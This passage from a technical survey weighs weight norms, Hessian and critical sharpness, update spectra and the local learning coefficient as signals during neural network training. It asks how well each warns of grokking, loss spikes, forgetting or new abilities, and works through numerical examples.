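| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm tested, although a few runs at the highest norm needed more than the initial limit of 30,000 steps. Over most of this range, each 15 per cent increase in the norm roughly tripled the delay. Rescaling the weights once, without controlling the norm afterwards, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back. In this network the norm strongly affects when grokking happens, but no particular value triggers it.

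An alarm based on a fixed norm would also need a new threshold for every setup. In Truong and colleagues' free runs, the norm at grokking was about 49 with a weight decay of 3 and about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3. It rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. The norm also did not change abruptly when the behaviour did. It fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while test accuracy climbed from 80 to 95 per cent.

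### Grokking without a falling norm

The norm can also rise during grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) saw this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. They explain the delay by "lazy" training, in which a network first fits the data while its internal features barely change, and only later learns better features. Large initial weights make a network lazy, which would explain Liu and colleagues' results. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant also makes it lazy. Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied by adjusting only that constant.

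*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why so many earlier networks needed weight decay by pointing to rounding. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, without changing its predictions. Eventually the correct logit so far exceeds the others that the computer rounds their contribution to zero. The gradient for the correct answer then vanishes and learning stops, sometimes before the network has begun to generalise. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the logits small. When the researchers replaced the usual conversion from logits to probabilities with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked without regularisation while their weight norms rose substantially.

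Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also saw grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay. Their networks learned from the output of a teacher network that had already grokked a related task, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training. The other two results are enough to show that grokking does not require a falling norm. An alarm triggered only by a falling norm would have missed the change in both.

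Truong and colleagues accept these counterexamples and limit their claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. Even in those networks, the norm may not be the best signal. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control with matched norms and concluded that a change in the network's internal representations was a closer precursor of generalisation than the norm.

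### Doubling the weights without changing the output

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a set of activations by their overall size. Suppose a weight matrix produces the activations 3 and 4. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the normalisation layer turns them into 0.85 and 1.13. If every weight in the matrix doubles, the activations become 6 and 8 and their root mean square becomes 7.07, so the normalised values are still 0.85 and 1.13. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rest of the network receives the same input, so the model's abilities are unchanged even though the norm of the matrix has doubled.

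What a layer computes can also change while the norm of its weights stays the same. Weights of 3 and 4 have the same norm as weights of 4 and 3, but swapping them may considerably change the layer's output.

Doubling the weights does affect later training, because an update of the same size then turns them through a smaller angle. *MuonGS* (2026) cites earlier derivations of this "effective learning rate", which for Adam-type optimisers is proportional to the learning rate divided by the norm. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, one run used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and another used 0.004 and 0.1. Their loss curves nearly coincided, but some attention matrices in the second run had about twice the norm. The equilibrium formula predicts this factor of two, since √(η/2λ) doubles. With both the learning rate and the norm doubled, the effective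 learning rate is the same.

A jump in the norm can also come from a numerical fault. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) examines repeated loss spikes in small networks that had already memorised their data. The rounding error that Prieto and colleagues described makes the gradients almost vanish, and Adam's running estimate of their size shrinks with them. When a few examples start to produce gradients again, Adam divides by this tiny estimate and takes a huge step. In networks with normalisation before the output layer and no weight decay, each spike inflates the norm, which lowers the effective learning rate. Computing the loss in a way that avoids the rounding error eliminated the spikes.

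Tracking the norm of the right layer instead of the total norm helps a little. In a one-layer transformer with normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17 per cent as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activations into logits, varied by only 3 to 5 per cent. No normalisation layer follows the unembedding, so its size still affects the output. But holding this norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and holding the norms of earlier layers had a similar effect.

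### Weight norms in language-model pretraining

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, strengthened the penalty on the norm in small networks and found thresholds at which the trained model abruptly lost accuracy. These transitions occur as the penalty changes, not over the course of a run, so the result doesn't show that the norm would reveal a transition between checkpoints. The norm may be of little use even in ordinary image classification. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used hidden Markov models to identify the L2 norm as important in grokking, but found that it rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images.

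There appears to be no published case in which a change in the weight norm revealed a new ability during language-model pretraining. Liu and colleagues had not seen clear grokking in large language models in 2022, and the later evidence for something similar in pretraining does not rely on the norm. The timescales also make the norm a less promising signal. The cleanup phase in modular addition lasted 4,600 steps, or 4.6 decay timescales. At the language-model settings above, the same number of timescales would take about 153,000 steps, longer than Pythia's entire training run. A fast transition, on the other hand, leaves weight decay little time to act. If induction heads formed over about 75 steps in K2-Horizon's largest model, weight decay at those settings would have shrunk the weights by 0.2 per cent at most.

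The choice of optimiser can change the norm curve or remove it. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that an optimiser without a conventional learning-rate schedule produces a differently shaped curve. Weight-normalised training, which *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) describes as a promising alternative to weight decay, resets the norms to fixed values after every update, so an alarm on those norms could never go off. A monitor could instead measure the angle between a layer's weights at two checkpoints, which rescaling doesn't affect, but the angle also depends on the learning rate.

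The norm is still worth recording for each layer, alongside the learning rate and weight decay. It can expose a wrongly set weight decay or a layer that is growing out of control, and it helps explain other signals. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, for instance, gradient norms rose late in training as the weight norms shrank, so a rising gradient norm does not necessarily mean that a loss spike is coming. The norm is a weak detector of new abilities because known optimiser settings explain most of its large movements, and an alarm shows which matrix changed size but not what the model can now do.

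## Measuring curvature with the Hessian and cheaper substitutes

The weight norm measures how far a network's weights are from zero, but not how the loss behaves around them. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, so it is high in a narrow valley and low on a plain. Two checkpoints can have the same loss and norm but very different curvature, and a change in curvature might mark a change in what the network computes.

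The Hessian holds all the curvature at one checkpoint. The entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j, which measures how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The loss curves upwards where the eigenvalue is positive and downwards where it is negative. The full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Most studies have found a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few big outliers, as Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*

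Researchers often summarize the Hessian's spectrum with two numbers, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 50 and the rest equal to 0.001. The sharpness is 50 and the trace is about 1,500. If the small eigenvalues double, the trace rises to about 2,500 while the sharpness stays at 50.

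Both numbers also depend on the size of the weights. Doubling the weights in front of a normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged but cuts the curvature along those weights to a quarter. Growth in the weight norm can therefore be mistaken for a flattening of the loss landscape.

### Estimating eigenvalues without the matrix

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. Programs instead compute the product of the Hessian and a chosen vector v, which is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights θ move along v:

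Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

for a small ε. Differentiating the loss twice gives the same product exactly.

Power iteration finds the sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the top eigenvector the most. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the top part doubles relative to the other each round and is about a thousand times larger after ten rounds. If they are 10 and 9.5, the same separation takes about 135 rounds. The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but combines the intermediate vectors, so it needs fewer rounds and gives several eigenvalues at once.

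Random vectors can also estimate the trace. If each entry of a vector v is chosen at random to be +1 or −1, then v·Hv is an estimate of the trace of H. For a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, and their average is the trace, 5. The off-diagonal entries cancel on average, and a modest number of random vectors often gives a usable estimate.

These methods work well on small networks. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain why they are harder to use on large ones. Computing sharpness can take hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge. Large models also rely on fast attention implementations such as Flash Attention, which typically don't support second derivatives. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used models of around 10 million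 parameters.

Measuring curvature on a single batch also introduces a bias, because it tends to exaggerate both ends of the spectrum. Suppose a network has two weights, and the curvatures along them are 3 and −1 on one batch and −1 and 3 on another. Each batch has a largest eigenvalue of 3 and a smallest of −1, but the average Hessian has a curvature of 1 in both directions. Cai and colleagues found that the bias at the negative end can be substantial, and developed a version of power iteration that estimates the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian.

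### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Sharpness matters to training because plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, as discussed with loss spikes. This limit arises because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. If η is 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, which halves the distance, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, which increases it.

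In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained on the full dataset at every step, sharpness usually rises to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there, at the "edge of stability". They called the rise progressive sharpening. At the edge, the loss no longer falls at every step but keeps falling over longer periods. The growing swings in the weights carry them to regions of lower curvature, which keeps training from diverging. It is less clear what causes the rise. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticises earlier work for presuming progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism.

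The limit changes with the optimiser. Kalra and colleagues derive these versions, where λ is the weight decay and β₁ sets how long Adam averages past gradients:

| Optimiser | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | 2/η − λ |
| AdamW | (2/η − λ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) |

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and β₁ at 0.9, the basic stability threshold, 2/η, is about 6,667. Weight decay lowers it by only 0.1. Averaging the gradients multiplies it by 19, to about 127,000, because a gradient that flips sign at every step mostly cancels out, leaving an average one nineteenth its size.

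For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian rescaled by the same typical gradient sizes that Adam uses to scale its updates. Published values are not always directly comparable, because some papers, including *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, put the factor of 19 into the Hessian instead of the limit.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian by measuring how far the weights can move before the loss rises, using the direction already computed for the next training update. The critical learning rate is the smallest step size along that direction that raises the loss above its current value, and critical sharpness is 2 divided by the critical learning rate.

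The search starts with a guessed step size. If that step lowers the loss, the program doubles the size until the step raises the loss above the current loss. If the first step raises the loss, the program halves the size until the step lowers it. Either way, the critical step lies between two sizes that differ by a factor of two. The program then tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the critical step, and repeats until the two ends are within a sixteenth of each other.

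Suppose a step of size s changes the loss by −10.8s + 4,000s². The exact critical step is then 0.0027 and the critical sharpness is 741. Starting from a guess of 0.001, the search runs as follows:

| Step size | Change in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0068 | Double the step |
| 0.002 | −0.0056 | Double the step |
| 0.004 | +0.0208 | Between 0.002 and 0.004 |
| 0.003 | +0.0036 | Between 0.002 and 0.003 |
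| 0.0025 | −0.0020 | Between 0.0025 and 0.003 |
| 0.00275 | +0.0006 | Between 0.0025 and 0.00275 |
| 0.002625 | −0.0008 | Between 0.002625 and 0.00275 |

The midpoint of the last interval is about 0.00269, which gives a critical sharpness of 744. Each row takes one forward pass, which computes the loss but not the gradients. Later searches start from the previous answer and usually need five or six passes. At this tolerance an estimate can be off by about 3 per cent, so small changes between checkpoints may be search error.

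Critical sharpness differs from Hessian sharpness. If the loss is close to quadratic, critical sharpness under plain gradient descent is an average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient that lies along each eigenvector. If 90 per cent lies in a direction with curvature 10 and 10 per cent in a direction with curvature 1,000, the average is 109. If the gradient then turns so that the shares are equal, the average rises to 505, although the Hessian has not changed.

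In small image classifiers that Kalra and colleagues trained on the full dataset at every step, Hessian sharpness rose gradually to the limit, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Anyone watching only critical sharpness would have seen an abrupt transition that was absent from the top Hessian eigenvalue. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually.

In a language model with about 100 million parameters, critical sharpness followed preconditioned sharpness throughout training. The researchers then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture in a stage called mid-training. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at first and then rose through the rest of both stages. This was the first demonstration of progressive sharpening in a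 language model of that size.

The public checkpoints did not include the optimiser's running averages, so the researchers rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the measurement over 100 more. They also used batches 60 times smaller than in the original run. Because batch size affects the limit on sharpness, the results show the trend in sharpness but not how close OLMo-2 was to that limit. A developer monitoring a live run already has the running averages and would not need to rebuild them.

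### Sharpness follows the schedule

The rise in OLMo-2's sharpness would be expected from its learning-rate schedule. After a warmup of 2,000 steps, the learning rate fell for the rest of training, which raised the limit on sharpness, allowing sharpness to rise too. The connection is clearer in the 100-million-parameter model. Its preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed level during a long stretch of constant learning rate, and rose when the learning rate came down.

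*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which mainly covers models with 93 and 170 million parameters, reports a similar early fall in sharpness. The top Hessian eigenvalues were very high after the first update and then dropped sharply. When the researchers cut warmup to 16 steps, the learning rate rose before the landscape had flattened, and the loss spiked or stalled. The early drop complicates the use of sharpness as a signal for induction heads, which form early and can do so during warmup, when sharpness would be expected to fall anyway.

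Batch size had a strong effect later in training, with smaller batches leading to wider valleys and larger batches to deeper ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise, which in their theory depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. As the theory predicts, the loss curve was nearly the same whether they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by 4 and multiplied the batch size by 4. A planned increase in batch size could therefore change the curvature as much as a cut in the learning rate.

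Cai and colleagues conducted the largest survey of the edge of stability in language models, examining more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at a range of learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. At many checkpoints, this critical rate was close to the learning rate in use. Training left the edge after a large enough cut in the learning rate, sometimes permanently, and stayed away from it when batches were small.

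The simulation is necessary because comparing sharpness with the textbook limit of 2/η is unreliable. Curvature varies between random batches, and this variation can make training unstable even when the average sharpness is below that limit.

An alarm set to go off at the edge of stability would do so during much of a healthy run. A better signal is the actual learning rate divided by the critical one, which shows how much room a run has left and removes the direct effect of the schedule. In the worked example, a learning rate of 0.002 would give a ratio of 0.74. When Cai and colleagues set the peak learning rate far too high, at 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of that peak and the final loss was worse.

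Sharpness is also a limited measure of a model's abilities. While a run stays at the edge of stability, the learning rate and batch size largely determine how sharp the loss landscape can be, so a model could learn a great deal with little change in sharpness.

### Warning of loss spikes

Curvature has a more direct link to loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* traces many of them to the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale its steps. When gradients shrink, this average decays and the preconditioned sharpness rises, even if the loss landscape stays the same. Once the sharpness passes the stability limit, gradients begin to grow, but an average over roughly the last thousand steps reacts too slowly to stop them. Because preconditioned sharpness depends partly on this average, it can't be computed from a checkpoint that contains only the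 weights.

Curvature along the gradient predicted these spikes better than the top eigenvalue. In a small network trained with Adam, the top eigenvalue exceeded the limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times. Curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit only when the loss spiked. This favours measuring curvature along the update direction, as critical sharpness does.

The rule that matched all seven spikes in the paper's 10-million-parameter transformer is less useful as an alarm because it can only flag a spike one step late. It filters out noise from random batches by taking the lowest value from the previous, current and next steps. The paper's largest model had 187 million parameters, and only one of its spikes is examined in detail. The paper reports that the Hessian calculations were demanding much beyond that size.

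The lead time is also short. In another small network, the top eigenvalue crossed the limit five steps before the spike, but large runs often save checkpoints hundreds of steps apart. Catching a spike this way would require measuring curvature every few steps during training. Six forward passes take about as much computation as two training steps on the same batch, so a monitor running at every step would have to use much smaller batches.

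Ghosh (2026) reports longer warnings in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, but the network had only 241 parameters. Sharpness crossed its limit at about step 10, and spikes followed 23 to 85 steps later. These lead times are all measured from the same crossing, so it signaled an unstable period but not when any particular spike would occur. The paper also proposes measuring how close the update rule's eigenvectors are to being parallel. This measure rose tenfold in the unstable period, but it gave no warning of the first two spikes and no clear signal with Adam.

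### Warning of forgetting

Relative critical sharpness, a variant of critical sharpness, can warn that training is about to damage an existing ability. It is based on the step size at which an update computed on one dataset begins to raise the loss on another. An alarm is fairly easy to interpret because the second dataset is the text on which the model is about to get worse.

Kalra and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 7B with mixtures of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness was about ten times higher for the original web text than for the other test sets, so even small updates risked making the model worse at predicting web text. Adding web text reduced this risk, and relative sharpness suggested a share of about 70 per cent. The researchers then trained the model on different mixtures for a billion tokens each. The best compromise between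 mathematics and general knowledge had about 60 per cent web text, close to the prediction.

### Does curvature change before a new ability?

The evidence here is much thinner. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25 to 58 per cent at a single checkpoint, 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Kalra and colleagues report no matching jump in critical sharpness. This is a weak negative result, because they were not testing for one and scoring only final answers can exaggerate a jump in accuracy. In a small transformer, Hessian statistics also did not show stage boundaries that the local learning coefficient detected.

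In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) give a theoretical reason to look at the negative end of the Hessian spectrum. They study two-layer networks trained on targets that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input. Gradient descent quickly learns the directions that show up in the gradient. The gradient gives almost no guidance towards the harder ones, so learning them requires finding a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Given enough training data, the Hessian develops a negative outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the hard directions while the weights are still nearly at right angles to them.

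This could explain some cases of grokking. In a simulation with a single neuron, training loss fell first, and the network generalised only after the neuron had turned towards the hidden direction. The researchers proved that the outlier appears, but its role in later learning is a hypothesis based on a heuristic argument and simulations.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so it misses negative outliers, and the trace sums millions of eigenvalues, so a single outlier may barely change it. Cai and colleagues observed negative curvature throughout language-model pretraining, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, so finding a negative eigenvalue would not be enough to identify an abrupt change. A monitor would have to detect a new outlier and determine what moving along its eigenvector changes in the model. POLCA does something similar with the sharpest directions,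 which it links to particular tokens.

A test for curvature that takes less compute than the Hessian is to check whether the order of two updates changes the resulting weights. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting point, and takes the steps in the opposite order. Without curvature, both routes would end at the same weights. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the product of the two step lengths. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu uses the median of five measurements.

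The alarm rule uses only past values, which is rare in this literature. It goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. Xu tested it on transformers with 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained either to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions or to track how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did.

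These alarms were early but poorly timed. At slow learning rates, they came after only 3 to 10 per cent of the steps it took to grok. Xu fits the lead time on the command task as 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. For T above about 40,000, the formula gives an impossible lead time, longer than T itself, so it can't forecast slow runs. Xu also amplified the defect directly during training, which sped up grokking by about 32 per cent on commands and 50 per cent on brackets but had no effect in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. These interventions are better evidence that the defect matters than its timing alone, though all the models were tiny and the results come from a single author.

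### The spectrum of recent updates

Some papers measure how the weights move instead of the loss around them. The method takes the last ten or so updates and puts the dot product of every pair into a Gram matrix. The square roots of the matrix's eigenvalues show how the movement is spread over directions. For example, two updates of length 3 and 4 give the values 5 and 0 if they point in the same direction, and 4 and 3 if they are at right angles. A large gap between neighbouring values means a few directions dominate the movement.

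Computing the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix takes almost no time. Storing the ten updates is the larger burden, because each is as big as the model.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), this gap changed before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and changed comparably in only one of 24 runs without it. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the ratio of neighbouring values averaged 1.40 before grokking in 12 runs and 2.83 in 12 controls without weight decay. Weight decay itself changes the updates, so the signal may reflect the optimiser setting rather than whether a network is about to generalise.

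*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes a fairer comparison. The gap shrank at least 15-fold in all 12 runs that grokked. It shrank by a comparable amount in one of six other runs, which had the same weight decay but used tasks that the network did not grok. Six runs are too few to estimate a reliable false-alarm rate. The paper also calculates the decline by comparing early values with those after grokking, which a live monitor could not do.

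The timing also varies between studies. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) found that the ratio in its two-layer network levelled off only after grokking, so it could be used to confirm the transition but not to predict it. A related measure, the share of all movement since the start of training that lies along one direction, began to fall before grokking on the bracket and modular arithmetic tasks, but only after grokking on the command task.

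The largest models in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* are a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For these models, Xu relates the gap to validation loss, not to the appearance of a known ability. An alarm would also have to specify in advance which gap to follow, and the paper is inconsistent about where the largest gap falls in the GPT-2 run. One passage places it after the third value, but the results table most often places it after the second. The position also depends on the optimiser, so a rule tuned on one training setup might follow the wrong gap in another.

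## Estimating the local learning coefficient at each checkpoint

Sharpness does not reflect the many Hessian eigenvalues that are close to zero. A zero eigenvalue can also mean either that changing the weights in that direction has no effect on the loss, or that the loss rises so slowly near the checkpoint that its second derivative is zero. The local learning coefficient (LLC) separates these cases. It measures degeneracy, the extent to which weights can change without changing the loss, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same predictions.

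### Degeneracy as a shrinking volume

Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss. Take all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the region they fill. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, write the volume for small ε as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

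The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, as in the examples below, the logarithm drops out.

Each of these three loss functions has two weights and a minimum of zero at the origin. The table gives the area of the low-loss region inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions:

| Loss | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
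|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 3.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0.037 | 0.00037 | 100 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0.76 | 0.080 | about 10 | 1/4 |

In the first case, the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent is 1. In the second, the region's width in each direction is proportional to ε^(1/4), so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The third loss is zero along both axes, so the region is a cross whose arms narrow slowly as ε falls.

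At the origin, the Hessians of the second and third losses are both zero, so no measure based on the Hessian there can distinguish them. Losses with different Hessians can also have the same LLC. The loss 10w₁² + 0.1w₂² has a sharpness of 20, ten times that of the first loss in the table, but its LLC is also 1 because stretching the disc into an ellipse does not change the exponent. It is therefore misleading to picture the LLC as the width of a valley.

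When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC works like a count of effective weights. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds 1/2, a weight with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and an unused weight adds nothing. If all d weights in a network have quadratic effects, the LLC is d/2.

### Why the theory suggests stages

Bayesian inference gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe's free energy formula describes how much probability gathers around a minimum w* after n examples:

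F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + smaller terms

L is the loss at w* on those examples. The region with the lowest free energy F has most of the probability. A low loss or a low LLC can therefore make a solution more probable, and the loss matters more as n grows because n grows faster than log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, after 10,000 examples the free energies are about 5,092 for A and 5,176 for B, so A is far more probable. After 40,000 examples they are about 20,106 for A and 19,918 for B, so B is far more probable. The free energies are equal at about 19,800 examples, and only 500 examples later B is about 90 times as probable as A. Steadily adding data can therefore cause an abrupt switch to a solution with lower loss and higher LLC, and a series of such switches would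 look like development in stages.

Unlike Bayesian inference, gradient descent moves a single set of weights along a path, so it can't jump to a distant region when that region becomes more probable. An earlier study cited by Hoogland and colleagues found rapid transitions under both processes in small autoencoders (networks that compress and then reconstruct their input), with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. No general theorem connects the two processes, so the formula is only a source of hypotheses about training.

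### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the low-loss volume of a network with millions of weights directly. Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that explores the neighbourhood at random:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The sampler aims to draw weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Here nβ, the sample size times the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the distribution favors low loss L(w), and γ controls how strongly it favors weights near the checkpoint w*.

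An example with a single weight, w, shows why this works. If the loss is aw² and the tether is negligible, the sampled values of w have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ) for any a. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is aw⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4. These values match the contributions of quadratic and quartic weights under the volume definition.

The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts from the checkpoint's weights. At each step, the program draws a batch of data, moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the batch's loss, pulls them towards the checkpoint, adds random noise to every weight and records the loss. After hundreds or thousands of steps in several chains, it averages the recorded losses. The chains update copies of the weights, so they don't affect the training run.

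Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of 21.7 for their language model. If a checkpoint had a loss of 4.0 and its chains averaged 5.5, the estimate would be 21.7 × 1.5, or about 33. These estimates are useful for comparing checkpoints, but they don't literally count effective weights. The model had 3.4 million weights, so its LLC would be 1.7 million if every weight had a quadratic effect. At this nβ, an estimate that high would require an excess loss of about 77,000 nats per token, whereas guessing uniformly among the model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of only 8.5.

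### Choosing the settings

The user has to choose the step size, nβ and γ. Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate along each chain, because bad settings leave recognisable traces:

| Running estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Explodes | The gradient steps are too large |
| Is still changing when the chain ends | The steps are too small |
| Falls, possibly below zero | The tether is too weak, and the chain has escaped to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint |

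They searched for good settings on the final checkpoint and tested them on earlier ones, since settings that work at the end of training can make the chains diverge near the beginning. A live run has no final checkpoint yet, so a monitor would have to use settings from a previous run or settings chosen early in the current one, which may not remain suitable.

In theory, β should be 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of training examples. For the language model's 5 million examples, nβ would then be about 324,000. Values this large force the sampler to take tiny steps, and the gradient overwhelms the noise that should drive exploration. Hoogland and colleagues therefore used the batch size, 100, in place of the number of examples, which gives an nβ of 21.7. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) report in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that this choice affects the estimates in practice,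 although multiplying by nβ should in principle cancel most of its effect. They also warn that the theorems guaranteeing accurate sampling rest on conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that don't always hold for neural networks, so the estimates may be systematically wrong.

The tether introduces a further dependence. Under exact sampling, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

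to the estimate. With the values that Urdshals and colleagues used for language models, an nβ of 30 and a γ of 300, a curvature of 100 contributes 0.45, a curvature of 10 contributes 0.25, and a curvature of 1 contributes only 0.05. The true contribution is 0.5 in every case. The estimate therefore responds to curvature even though the LLC itself doesn't. Rescaling the weights in front of a normalisation layer, which changes the curvature but not the output, could shift the estimate too, so the LLC is best read alongside the weight norm.

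A weaker tether would reduce this problem but increase the error at checkpoints that aren't at a local minimum. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. If the loss slopes at the checkpoint, the chains drift downhill and the estimate comes out too low. A constant slope of size g lowers the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ, which is 3 for a slope of 1 at the settings above. Negative curvature, which Cai and colleagues observed throughout language-model pretraining, is a more serious problem because the tether can't keep the chain near the checkpoint if the curvature is stronger than γ/(nβ), which is 10 here.

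Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the term that keeps samples near the checkpoint was strong enough. They leave open why the estimates are stable, but suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the checkpoint. Stable estimates can still reveal changes, but we can't use the theorems about minima to interpret those changes.

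### Ten stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tested the LLC on two models. The first was a two-layer transformer language model without feed-forward layers, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The second had about 52,000 weights and learned to do linear regression on examples in its input. Each input contained up to eight pairs, each with a vector x of four numbers and a single number y. The y values came from a linear rule plus some noise, and the rule differed from one input to the next. To predict each y, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs.

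The LLC curve divided each run into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens; starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; use of context improves |
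| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts values near zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None |

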